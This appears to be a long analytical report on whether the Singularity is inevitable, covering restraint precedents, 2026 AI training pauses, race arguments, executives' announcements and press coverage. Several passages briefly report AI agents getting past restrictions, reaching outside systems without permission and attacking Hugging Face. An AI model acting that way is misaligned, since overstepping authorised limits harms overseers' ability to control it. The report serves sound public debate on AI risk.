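People often leave valuable technologies undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. But these are mostly cases of delay, and a technology can be delayed and still be inevitable.

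Grace also lists recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. After a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, the work resumed under guidelines that prohibited some experiments. As with AI, researchers raised the alarm before any disaster had occurred. But the biologists belonged to a small field that relied mainly on public money, and no company had spent billions of dollars on the work. They also paused only briefly, and genetic engineering later became a large industry. Recombinant DNA is therefore a good precedent for pausing AI and attaching conditions to it, but not for preventing it.

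Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban the practice, although no binding worldwide treaty does. Grace makes a similar point about genetically modifying humans. She thinks it could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

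Cloning differs from AI mainly in what a country gains by going ahead when others hold back. A cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up and gives an army or a company no obvious advantage, whereas a better AI can bring in revenue within months. Most people also find human cloning repugnant, while hundreds of millions of people use AI. On the other hand, AI development is much harder to hide, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, while a small clinic could attempt cloning in secret.

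*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* concludes from historical cases of restraint that inevitability is "a choice, not a physical law", but concedes that the analogies are imperfect. People's restraint over cloning refutes the rule that they will do anything that is possible, but we can't infer from it whether they would show the same restraint if the rewards were much larger.

### What happened in 2026

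In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, so that the world could gain time if it chose to. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They also accepted a large part of Vinge's argument, writing that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

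Some companies then slowed down anyway. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

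In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling. OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and some other work with its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The pauses were a response to several incidents in which AI agents got past their restrictions and reached outside computer systems without permission.

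The race argument looks wrong as a claim that no company will ever give up time or revenue, but better as a claim that progress will continue even if some do. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run of this kind before the end of August and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Google released four leading Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, over a period that included the months in which the company paused some of its training.

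Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to stop in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, in effect adopting the race argument as company policy. President Trump was no more willing to impose a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

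Amodei went further on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment with human values. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, although smaller research projects continued. It also paused general releases of new frontier models.

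Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of that lead. This is a real sacrifice, but we can't infer from it what Anthropic would do if a delay would erase the whole lead.

Amodei also wants a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. He would like Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model takes three months to train and needs the previous model's help, a 14-day wait would cut a company from about four generations a year to about 3.5, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it to between 2 and 2.4. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could start training the next model with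 help from older ones.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Some critics suspect that such proposals serve the companies' own interests. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI start-up Argil, objects that regulation would let laboratories that can afford large legal teams write the rules and keep others out. If he is right, competition does not always push companies to go faster, because the leaders may profit from a slowdown that binds everyone.

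### Could a slowdown hold?

In the same essay, Amodei rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. These are mainly reasons not to want a pause. They show that a pause is infeasible only if we also assume that authoritarian states would carry on and could not be brought into an agreement. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, so he evidently thinks at least one company could stop.

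In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead would last.

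How long the lead would last depends partly on how much Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories so closely. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that already work and avoid expensive dead ends. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

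This weakens the claim that any American delay would give China the lead, though it is less reassuring about a long halt. A close rival slows down when the leader does, but it does not have to stop, and a halt of several years would outlast even a 14-month lead. Preventing superintelligence for good would eventually require other countries to agree not to build it.

An agreement to slow AI development can be enforced only if compliance can be checked. Developers use a great deal of computing power, which inspectors could monitor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose what they use their chips for and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then have to move chips from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. In one example, the share used to improve capabilities falls from 64%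 to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is too short to solve the problem, but would use it to set up something more durable.

Nobody has tested such a system on AI companies, let alone on rival governments. It would also be harder to run if falling training costs let smaller groups catch up. But the race argument holds only if enforcement is impossible, and its supporters have shown only that it would be difficult. Grace warns against assuming that every economic incentive is unlimited and that temporary delays are worthless. A treaty might still delay AI development by ten years even if some countries broke it.

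### Can belief in the race create it?

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in inevitability intensifies the race to build AGI. A company or government that thinks somebody will certainly build it has a strong reason to get there first. Its rivals see it speed up and do the same, which seems to confirm that nobody could have stopped. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

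Grace's game shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds, and a player thinks the other will build with probability q:

average result of building = −1 − 5q

average result of refraining = −10q

Building is better if q is above 0.2. A player who sees only a one-in-four chance that the other is building should therefore build, even though both would prefer that neither did. If we again count destruction as a loss of 100 units, the threshold rises to 0.92. Players who fear the technology less therefore need less suspicion of each other to start a race.

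Fisher and Severini do not measure how much this matters in practice. Companies might spend just as much on AI because customers pay for it, whatever their leaders believe about the future. But if belief does drive the race, the outcome is not strictly inevitable, because people could change it by changing their minds or by giving one another good evidence of restraint.

The belief can also prompt people to prepare. Bostrom argues that there may be traps people can avoid only if they see them coming. Vinge thinks the Singularity is unavoidable, but he reminds his readers that "we are the initiators" and compares it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thinks people can still choose starting conditions that make the result less harmful. One signatory of the July letter wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion" in a comment that also called for tools to control the pace of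 the riskiest capabilities before anyone needs them.

But people can prepare for a Singularity without being certain that it will happen. Someone who puts the chance at 50% has reason both to prepare and to work on a treaty to stop it, while someone who is certain that nothing can prevent it has reason to prepare but not to work on a treaty.

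## What have technology leaders said about its arrival?

What technology leaders say in public matters because belief in inevitability may speed up the race. In 2021, Sam Altman predicted enormous change from AI. By the autumn of 2026, he and several others had announced that the Singularity was under way, though by then most of them had come to mean something more modest by the word.

### "Unstoppable" in 2021, "gentle" in 2025

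Altman came closest to the inevitability claim in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He forecast that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. They would do assembly-line work within ten years and almost everything, including scientific discovery, in later decades. Altman then wrote, "This technological revolution is unstoppable." Dave Karpf quotes the forecast in a newsletter post on AI hype that criticises the essay.

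The five-year forecast has held up well, because people now use chatbots for both purposes. But a correct forecast doesn't show that the outcome was inevitable. A doctor can correctly predict that a patient will keep smoking, even though the patient could have stopped.

Altman left part of the outcome open, warning in a passage that ayjay (2025) reproduces that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt. Even so, his position is close to technological determinism.

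Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is much milder. Altman writes that the Singularity "happens bit by bit" and that people soon take each new wonder for granted. He predicts that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes. He describes superintelligence as close but not yet built.

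Altman says AI tools will help researchers build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguishes this from an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code". Fortune (2025) also read the passage as describing researchers who use AI. As evidence that AI helps researchers, Altman cites scientists who say it has made them two or three times as productive. He describes larger effects only conditionally, saying that progress would be much faster if people could do ten years of research in a year or a month.

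The event horizon is an odd metaphor for this essay because it suggests a future that nobody can see or turn back from. Altman predicts that AI systems will likely find novel insights in 2026 and that robots may do real-world tasks in 2027. He also asks people to solve the safety problems and then spread superintelligence widely, so he evidently thinks they can still influence the result. The metaphor also implies a threshold, while he describes exponential progress as "one smooth curve".

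*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, describes Altman's essay as meant to persuade as well as inform, starting with its title. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Mowshowitz is right that gradual change is not necessarily safe, because AI could improve a little every month and still end up beyond anyone's control.

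### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that the world had entered the Singularity, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) reports that Patrick Collison, joint chief executive of the payments company Stripe, opened a company conference on 29 April by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity", counting from 1 January.

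Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used a milder phrase to close the keynote of Google's developer conference on 19 May: "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026) that he and his colleagues had debated whether to use the line, and that to him the term "means the era that we're in" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*).

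These two descriptions don't quite match, because "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead and "era" implies that it has begun. His other remarks suggest that he thinks it is still to come. Parekh, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps up on AGI*, quotes a report that Hassabis called today's AI agents a "practice run" for AGI. Hassabis also repeated the foothills line in a conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he worried about a race to the bottom between laboratories and called for "smart regulation", which would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome.

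Musk returned to the subject on 22 July, writing "We are in the Singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Altman's best-known remark came out on 25 July, in an episode of the *Relentless* podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment."

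Several reports get this order wrong. TechCentral wrote that Musk "agreed" with Altman. Shivam wrote in *AI singularity explained* that Musk endorsed Altman's framing, although the article includes Musk's dated post. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* puts Musk first, but gives the gap as "a few weeks". The wrong order makes it look as if Musk had considered Altman's judgement and confirmed it. Musk could have heard the episode before posting only if someone gave him early access, and Altman may have recorded it before Musk's post appeared, so we can't treat either remark as a check on the other.

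Neither man explained what he meant. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman said this was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be "hugely positive". Shivam observes that Altman was making a claim about a word, not about a new capability. This seems right, because Altman did not name anything AI could do on 25 July that it could not do a month earlier.

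In an August letter to investors, Stripe's Patrick Collison, his brother John and their colleague William Gaybrick called 1 January the "beginning of the singularity". They meant a major turning point in long-term trends, Primack and Lawler (2026) report in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. According to Free Press Journal, they admitted the term was vague and possibly overused, and they cited a sharp rise in the rate at which people were starting companies.

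Growth in the number of new companies is weak evidence of a Singularity. AI makes it cheaper to start a business, but more businesses may not produce more of what people want. For example, the surge in new apps since 2025 did not increase the use of new apps. The number of new companies also doesn't show whether AI is improving AI.

### Jack Clark at the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He said there was convincing evidence from 2026 that the Singularity had begun, and then said that "the singularity is here". When he published the speech as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), he wrote more cautiously of its "early stages".

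In June, Clark had told Wisdom of Crowds that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade, and named 2028 when pressed. This is consistent with the lecture, where he defines the Singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. That could happen before any AI can design its successor alone.

Most of Clark's evidence concerns what AI can do. In the full text, published in his newsletter, *Import AI*, he reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. He also describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to score in the high eighties, in percent. But when the physicists checked its supposed mistakes, they found that several were errors in their own answers, and Astra's final score was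 49 out of 50.

This is impressive, but it doesn't show that science as a whole is moving faster, which Clark's definition requires. Clark himself says that science will speed up "in the coming years". He also warns that having many proposed drugs is little use if researchers can test only a few, and asks governments to help new discoveries reach clinics and factories sooner.

Clark offers one number for the economy. If AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and businesses adopt it quickly, Anthropic's modelling suggests that American output could reach $44 trillion in 2030. Output was roughly $31 trillion in 2025, so this implies growth of:

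(44/31)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 7% a year

At that rate, the economy would double about every ten years. Clark does not say whether the figure includes inflation, which would make real growth lower. Even 7% would be extraordinary for a rich country, though it is far below Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles within months. Clark also quotes Vernor Vinge's description of the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". The estimate is hard to reconcile with that description, because it comes from an Anthropic model that would also have to be discarded if people had already reached that point.

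Much of the lecture is about decisions that people can still make. Clark wants the strictest human oversight when AI does biological research, and says companies will have to decide how closely to supervise AI that works on AI. He warns that they could otherwise lose control of the technology, and expects the world will need rules for it. He asks how far people should insist on understanding what AI discovers, and says he has no simple answer. He ends by calling for foresight and "restraint", which he considers the hardest and noblest human quality, and says people need to develop AI "slowly and deliberately".

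He had made a similar argument on a panel the day before. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes. But he thought people could get the technology under control if they took it seriously. He also thought companies should not make the decisions alone. In The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*, he says safety testing should not be completely voluntary.

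Someone can therefore believe that the Singularity has begun and still think that something can be done about it. Rapid scientific progress can slow down again, for example because governments restrict certain research. Clark would contradict himself only if he defined "singularity" as a process that nobody could control any longer, and he doesn't.

He sometimes sounds more fatalistic. He describes a world with a billion or ten billion virtual scientists as "coming right for us" and tells governments to get ready, without asking whether they want it. He also urges countries to build laboratories and robots for AI to use, which would speed its spread into the rest of the economy by removing bottlenecks. Wanting better AI to arrive more slowly is consistent with wanting people to benefit sooner from the AI they have, but later, more powerful models could use the new laboratories too.

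### Coming, begun or arrived?

The table compares the main statements with the four claims in the Singularity hypothesis: the trigger, the self-feeding series, the spread to other technology, and unforeseeable change. The last column covers only what each speaker said on that occasion.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Status | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2021 | "This technological revolution is unstoppable" | Coming | Trigger and spread |
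| Altman | June 2025 | "the takeoff has started" | Begun | An early form of the series; spread as a forecast |
| Hassabis | 19 May 2026 | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Beginning | Early spread, in science and mathematics |
| Musk | 22 July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | Arrived | None specified |
| Altman | 25 July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Arrived | None specified |
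| The Collisons and Gaybrick | 19 August 2026 | "beginning of the singularity" | Begun | Spread, in business; some loss of foresight |
| Clark | 17 October 2026 | "The singularity is here" | Begun | All four, in weaker forms |

Only the oldest statement calls the change unstoppable, and it refers to a technological revolution without naming the Singularity. The two clearest announcements of an arrival give the least detail about what has arrived. Clark's statement is the broadest, but he hedges each claim. For example, he says AI "is contributing to its own development", which is true of any system that helps a programmer at an AI company.

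Vinge described the Singularity as a break in history. Hassabis describes it as an era, Stripe as a turning point in trends, and Altman as something that happens bit by bit. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's. That description fits Vinge better, because Kurzweil also expected a smooth curve, even though he called the result a rupture. Altman has therefore mostly returned to the school of accelerating change, which never required a triggering event, rather than invented a new meaning.

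It is reasonable to use "Singularity" to mean a gradual change, since the Industrial Revolution did not begin on a particular day either. But a claim about gradual change is easier to satisfy and harder to test. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people could treat each new thing that AI learns to do as another sign that the Singularity has arrived. By contrast, researchers can at least try to measure whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

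Someone who hears that the Singularity is here may still have the old meaning in mind and conclude that machines are already improving themselves beyond anyone's control, although Altman's essay describes something far more limited. Other terms have drifted in a similar way. Superintelligence, as usually defined, does not exist yet, but The Business Times reports that the American government has started to call AI in general "super intelligence", and that the US Treasury wanted other IMF members to adopt the name in a joint statement.

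### What the sceptics replied

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was asked whether the Singularity had arrived and answered, "No, and nor does Altman." He pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. His reply is strong if the Singularity requires AI to carry out AI research largely by itself. Altman could answer that a gradual Singularity starts earlier, but he would then be claiming much less than most people thought he meant.

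It is unclear where Russell's reply first appeared. TechCentral credits Forbes, while Shivam credits Business Insider. Shivam is unreliable on this point because the same article credits Forbes with an interview that the analyst Brian Jackson gave to Fortune. Shivam also credits Business Insider with a reply from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". This is the distinction between fast exponential growth and runaway growth.

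In comments that Shivam and The Week trace to Business Insider, Nick Bostrom says he sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as it works. He compares current AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This would limit AI as a researcher, because people improve at research partly by remembering what failed.

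Bostrom also compares the Singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller can cross the event horizon without noticing anything unusual, and people might enter the Singularity the same way. If so, neither Altman nor his critics can be sure whether people have crossed it. But the comparison assumes a point of no return. Gravity stops the traveller from turning back, whereas OpenAI was able to pause some of its training weeks after Altman said that the moment had come. AI would have a similar horizon only if something made stopping impossible, such as an AI that people could no longer switch off.

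Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied on Substack that Altman was "simply aping Elon" and that none of the executives had defined what they meant, The Week reports. The first charge is doubtful, because Altman had said in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, seven months before Musk's January post. The second is fair to Musk and to Altman's podcast remark, but less fair to Hassabis, who had said what he meant by the word.

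Marcus also wrote that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed is the main reason they don't. This is the most direct denial of inevitability among the replies. He is right that people are physically able to shut AI off, but he leaves out companies' fear of their rivals. His argument also doesn't justify his confidence in ruling out a Singularity this decade, because being able to switch off today's AI doesn't show how quickly AI will improve.

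Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the Singularity and conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week, which does not name the original source. In March, he had said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two views are compatible, since AI could match people at most tasks without setting off an intelligence explosion. Shivam is therefore wrong to count the March remark as an early announcement of the Singularity.

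Some critics set a stricter test for the singularity than the hypothesis does. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, similarly said that AI systems "do not want anything". Goals of its own would make an AI more dangerous, but I. J. Good's argument does not require them. An AI that designed a better AI on its owners' instructions could also start the series of ever better AIs.

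One of the people Business Insider asked, James Barrat, did agree with Altman. Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". But he saw the Singularity's arrival as a warning, whereas Altman had described it as good news.

### What the speakers stand to gain

All these speakers have something to gain from the attention. Stripe processes payments for 88% of the companies on a Forbes list of 50 leading AI firms, so it earns more when AI businesses grow. Primack and Lawler also report that Stripe cited the importance of the moment as a reason to stay private. On the day its letter became public, Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter connects software developers to AI models. The purchase suggests that Stripe's leaders believe what they say about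 AI, although it could also make sense if they expected only steady growth in AI use.

Altman needs investors to pay for enormous data centres, and a company that seems to be starting the Singularity is easier to pitch to them than one with a good chatbot. On the podcast, he also called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying", which made his own sound more attractive. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom ayjay quotes, contrasts Altman's grand predictions of 2021 with OpenAI's later plans to make money from advertising and pornography. That contrast is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because a company that expects superintelligence still needs revenue until then.

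Some evidence also suggests that Altman was not simply trying to raise money. He has held broadly the same view since at least 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that he signalled OpenAI would not go ahead with a stock-market listing amid growing safety risks. Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed after his January post but before his July one.

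The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so Huang benefits when people think AI is powerful but not when they think it is dangerous enough to restrict. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising AI hype. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check than to anyone's announcement.

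Clark is unusually open about his position, writing that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps make it happen, and that he wants to be clear about his own "culpability". He also had a very large financial interest. Nine days after his lecture, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* put the company's expected value at about $1.5 trillion at the time, down from $2 trillion in August.

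Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, which makes a prospectus a useful comparison with a speech. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that if AI helps to build future models, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also says that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and make them safe.

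These warnings describe what could happen, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is. The IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. It also isn't obvious that such warnings help sell shares, since they may make the product sound powerful but also give investors reasons to worry about regulation, lawsuits and delays.

The prospectus also shows how much Anthropic depends on rapid progress. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do not adopt them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that the company will not slow down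 on its own. Five weeks after the filing, however, Anthropic postponed its next main training run without waiting for its competitors, which supports another of his conclusions, that the prospectus understates how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

According to Shivam, Anthropic had written earlier in the year that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". A company can believe this and still think competition forces it to pursue self-improving AI.

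## Do popular media treat it as inevitable, and why?

Most people heard about these announcements from journalists. A journalist who writes "Altman says the Singularity is here" reports the claim without endorsing it. To treat the Singularity as inevitable, the journalist would have to say that nobody could prevent it, without attributing that view to anyone. Little of the July 2026 coverage did that, although some of its wording made the Singularity sound unstoppable.

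### Reporting a claim or endorsing it

ABC News used the verb "claims" in its headline, which hints at doubt. The American Bazaar used the more neutral "says" in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (Mullick, 2026). In Russia, Life.ru described the developer of ChatGPT as "announcing" the start of the era in the headline of *ИИ выходит из-под контроля?* (2026). That verb makes the claim sound more like a fact, because people usually announce events rather than opinions.

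Other headlines posed questions or reported disagreement. The Week asked whether we had reached the Singularity, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* asked how anyone would know. In Israel, Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* asked whether people had passed the point of no return. Van Rooyen (2026), writing for TechCentral, put the disagreement in the headline, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*. Shivam, writing for India's Business Standard, explained why technology leaders "say it has already started", with a line below the headline about unconvinced experts.

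The Chinese article *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！* came closest to endorsing the claim. The financial news site Wallstreetcn republished it from the technology outlet Xin Zhiyuan. Wallstreetcn's headline attributes the claim to Altman and Musk, but the text opens with "The singularity has arrived!" without attributing the statement to anyone.

| Report | Form of the headline | Doubters quoted |
|---|---|---|
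| ABC News | "Claims" | None |
| Shivam | "Say" | Stuart Russell, Roman Yampolskiy and others |
| The Week | Question | Gary Marcus, Nick Bostrom and others |
| Live Science | "Claim", then a question | Jon Crowcroft, Anil Seth and Gary Marcus |
| van Rooyen | Disagreement | Benjamin Rosman |
| Srugim | Question | Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter |
| Wallstreetcn | Exclamation | None |

Five of the seven reports quote people who doubt that the Singularity has arrived, so a reader could easily find those doubts. The seven are not a random sample, and they are far too few to show how the world's media covered the story.

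None of the seven says outright that the Singularity was bound to happen. An event can happen without having been inevitable, as many wars have. But Altman and Musk didn't define the word, so journalists supplied their own definitions, which often include a loss of control. According to ABC News, Altman claimed that AI could now improve itself, "unleashing rapid progress that may prove difficult to fully control". The remarks it quotes from him don't mention self-improvement or control. Live Science defines the Singularity as a point after which people can no longer predict or control technology. Anyone who accepts that definition and believes Altman will conclude that it is already too late to stop.

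The Chinese article is less fatalistic than its first line. It says people would permanently lose control once AI could design and train its own successors, a warning it credits to a Bloomberg opinion column. But it also says humanity is at a crossroads, which presumably means people can still choose what happens.

### Wikipedia's wording

In 2018, Wikipedia opened its Singularity article with the hypothesis that superintelligence "will abruptly trigger" runaway growth, and that an intelligent agent "would enter" a series of self-improvements. By November 2026, Wikipedia described the Singularity as a "hypothetical event" and said that an agent "could eventually enter" a feedback loop.

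The "will" of 2018 was part of the hypothesis, so the later wording doesn't necessarily show a retreat from certainty. An editor can write "the hypothesis is that AI will do this" without believing it. The later wording describes a weaker hypothesis, which is easier to accept. Many people who doubt that AI will abruptly transform the world would agree that it could eventually start improving itself.

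The later opening is more tentative about whether the Singularity will happen, but it makes a loss of control part of the definition. It describes growth that accelerates "beyond human control", whereas the 2018 opening mentioned only "unfathomable changes".

The rest of the 2018 article favored inevitability in one place and opposed it in another. It said that there were several paths to an intelligence explosion and that "for a singularity to not occur they would all have to fail". This overlooks that people could decide not to take any of them. But it also said that Jaron Lanier "refutes" the idea that the Singularity is inevitable, which implies that he proved it false. By November 2026, editors had removed the sentence about paths from the matching passage and changed "refutes" to "denies". Both changes made the article more neutral. Two versions eight years apart don't show when or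 why editors made these changes, so we can't treat them as a response to the announcements of 2026.

### What studies of news coverage have measured

The largest recent study suggests that American and Canadian journalists were more wary of AI than journalists elsewhere. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of the 48,201 articles that mentioned AI, 8,924 were mainly about it, and they compared these with 4,000 of the rest.

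Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then summarized the moral of every article in a sentence, picked two or three keywords for that moral, and classified the article as positive, neutral or negative. The morals of North American articles included words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" more often than those of articles from elsewhere, and words such as "progress" and "prosperity" less often.

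However, North American journalists were more negative about everything. The table gives the estimated chance that an article was negative.

| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American articles about AI were therefore *less* negative than the region's other articles. They were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the difference in tone. This adjustment may go too far. An article about a danger is likely to be negative because of its subject, so removing the effect of negativity could also remove some of the caution that Piper and Pearman set out to measure.

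The method seems good enough to detect broad differences. In a sample of 100 articles, human readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the two models agreed only modestly on which keywords were most common, so the ranking of individual words is less reliable.

Caution also doesn't imply a belief in inevitability, since an article can be cautionary whether it warns that nobody can stop AI or calls for a ban. Piper and Pearman count regulation as a theme of caution, and a journalist who discusses regulation assumes at least that governments can do something. The study also ends almost two years before the announcements of July 2026.

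*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis of higher education journals by Bearman and colleagues, who found that academics often discussed AI as an "imperative change". This resembles technological determinism, because it leaves universities to decide only how to adapt. But these academics were writing for other academics, so the finding is weak evidence about popular media.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews research on press coverage of AI, including a study that found state-aligned Chinese media conveyed national pride and optimism and hardly mentioned risk. The Wallstreetcn article, by contrast, describes lost controls and a missing pause button, so a study of state-aligned outlets may not tell us much about commercial ones in the same country.

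None of these studies measures how often journalists present the Singularity, or advanced AI, as inevitable. Researchers could do so by taking every sentence about the future of AI and recording whether it uses "will", "could" or "if", and whether the journalist attributes the prediction to someone else. Until somebody does this, the belief that popular media treat the Singularity as inevitable rests on examples, and most of the examples from July 2026 do not present it as inevitable.

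### Where journalists get their material

Even journalists who doubt the Singularity can make it sound certain, perhaps partly because they rely on AI companies for news. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that industry played a large part in British coverage of AI in 2018, well before chatbots became popular.

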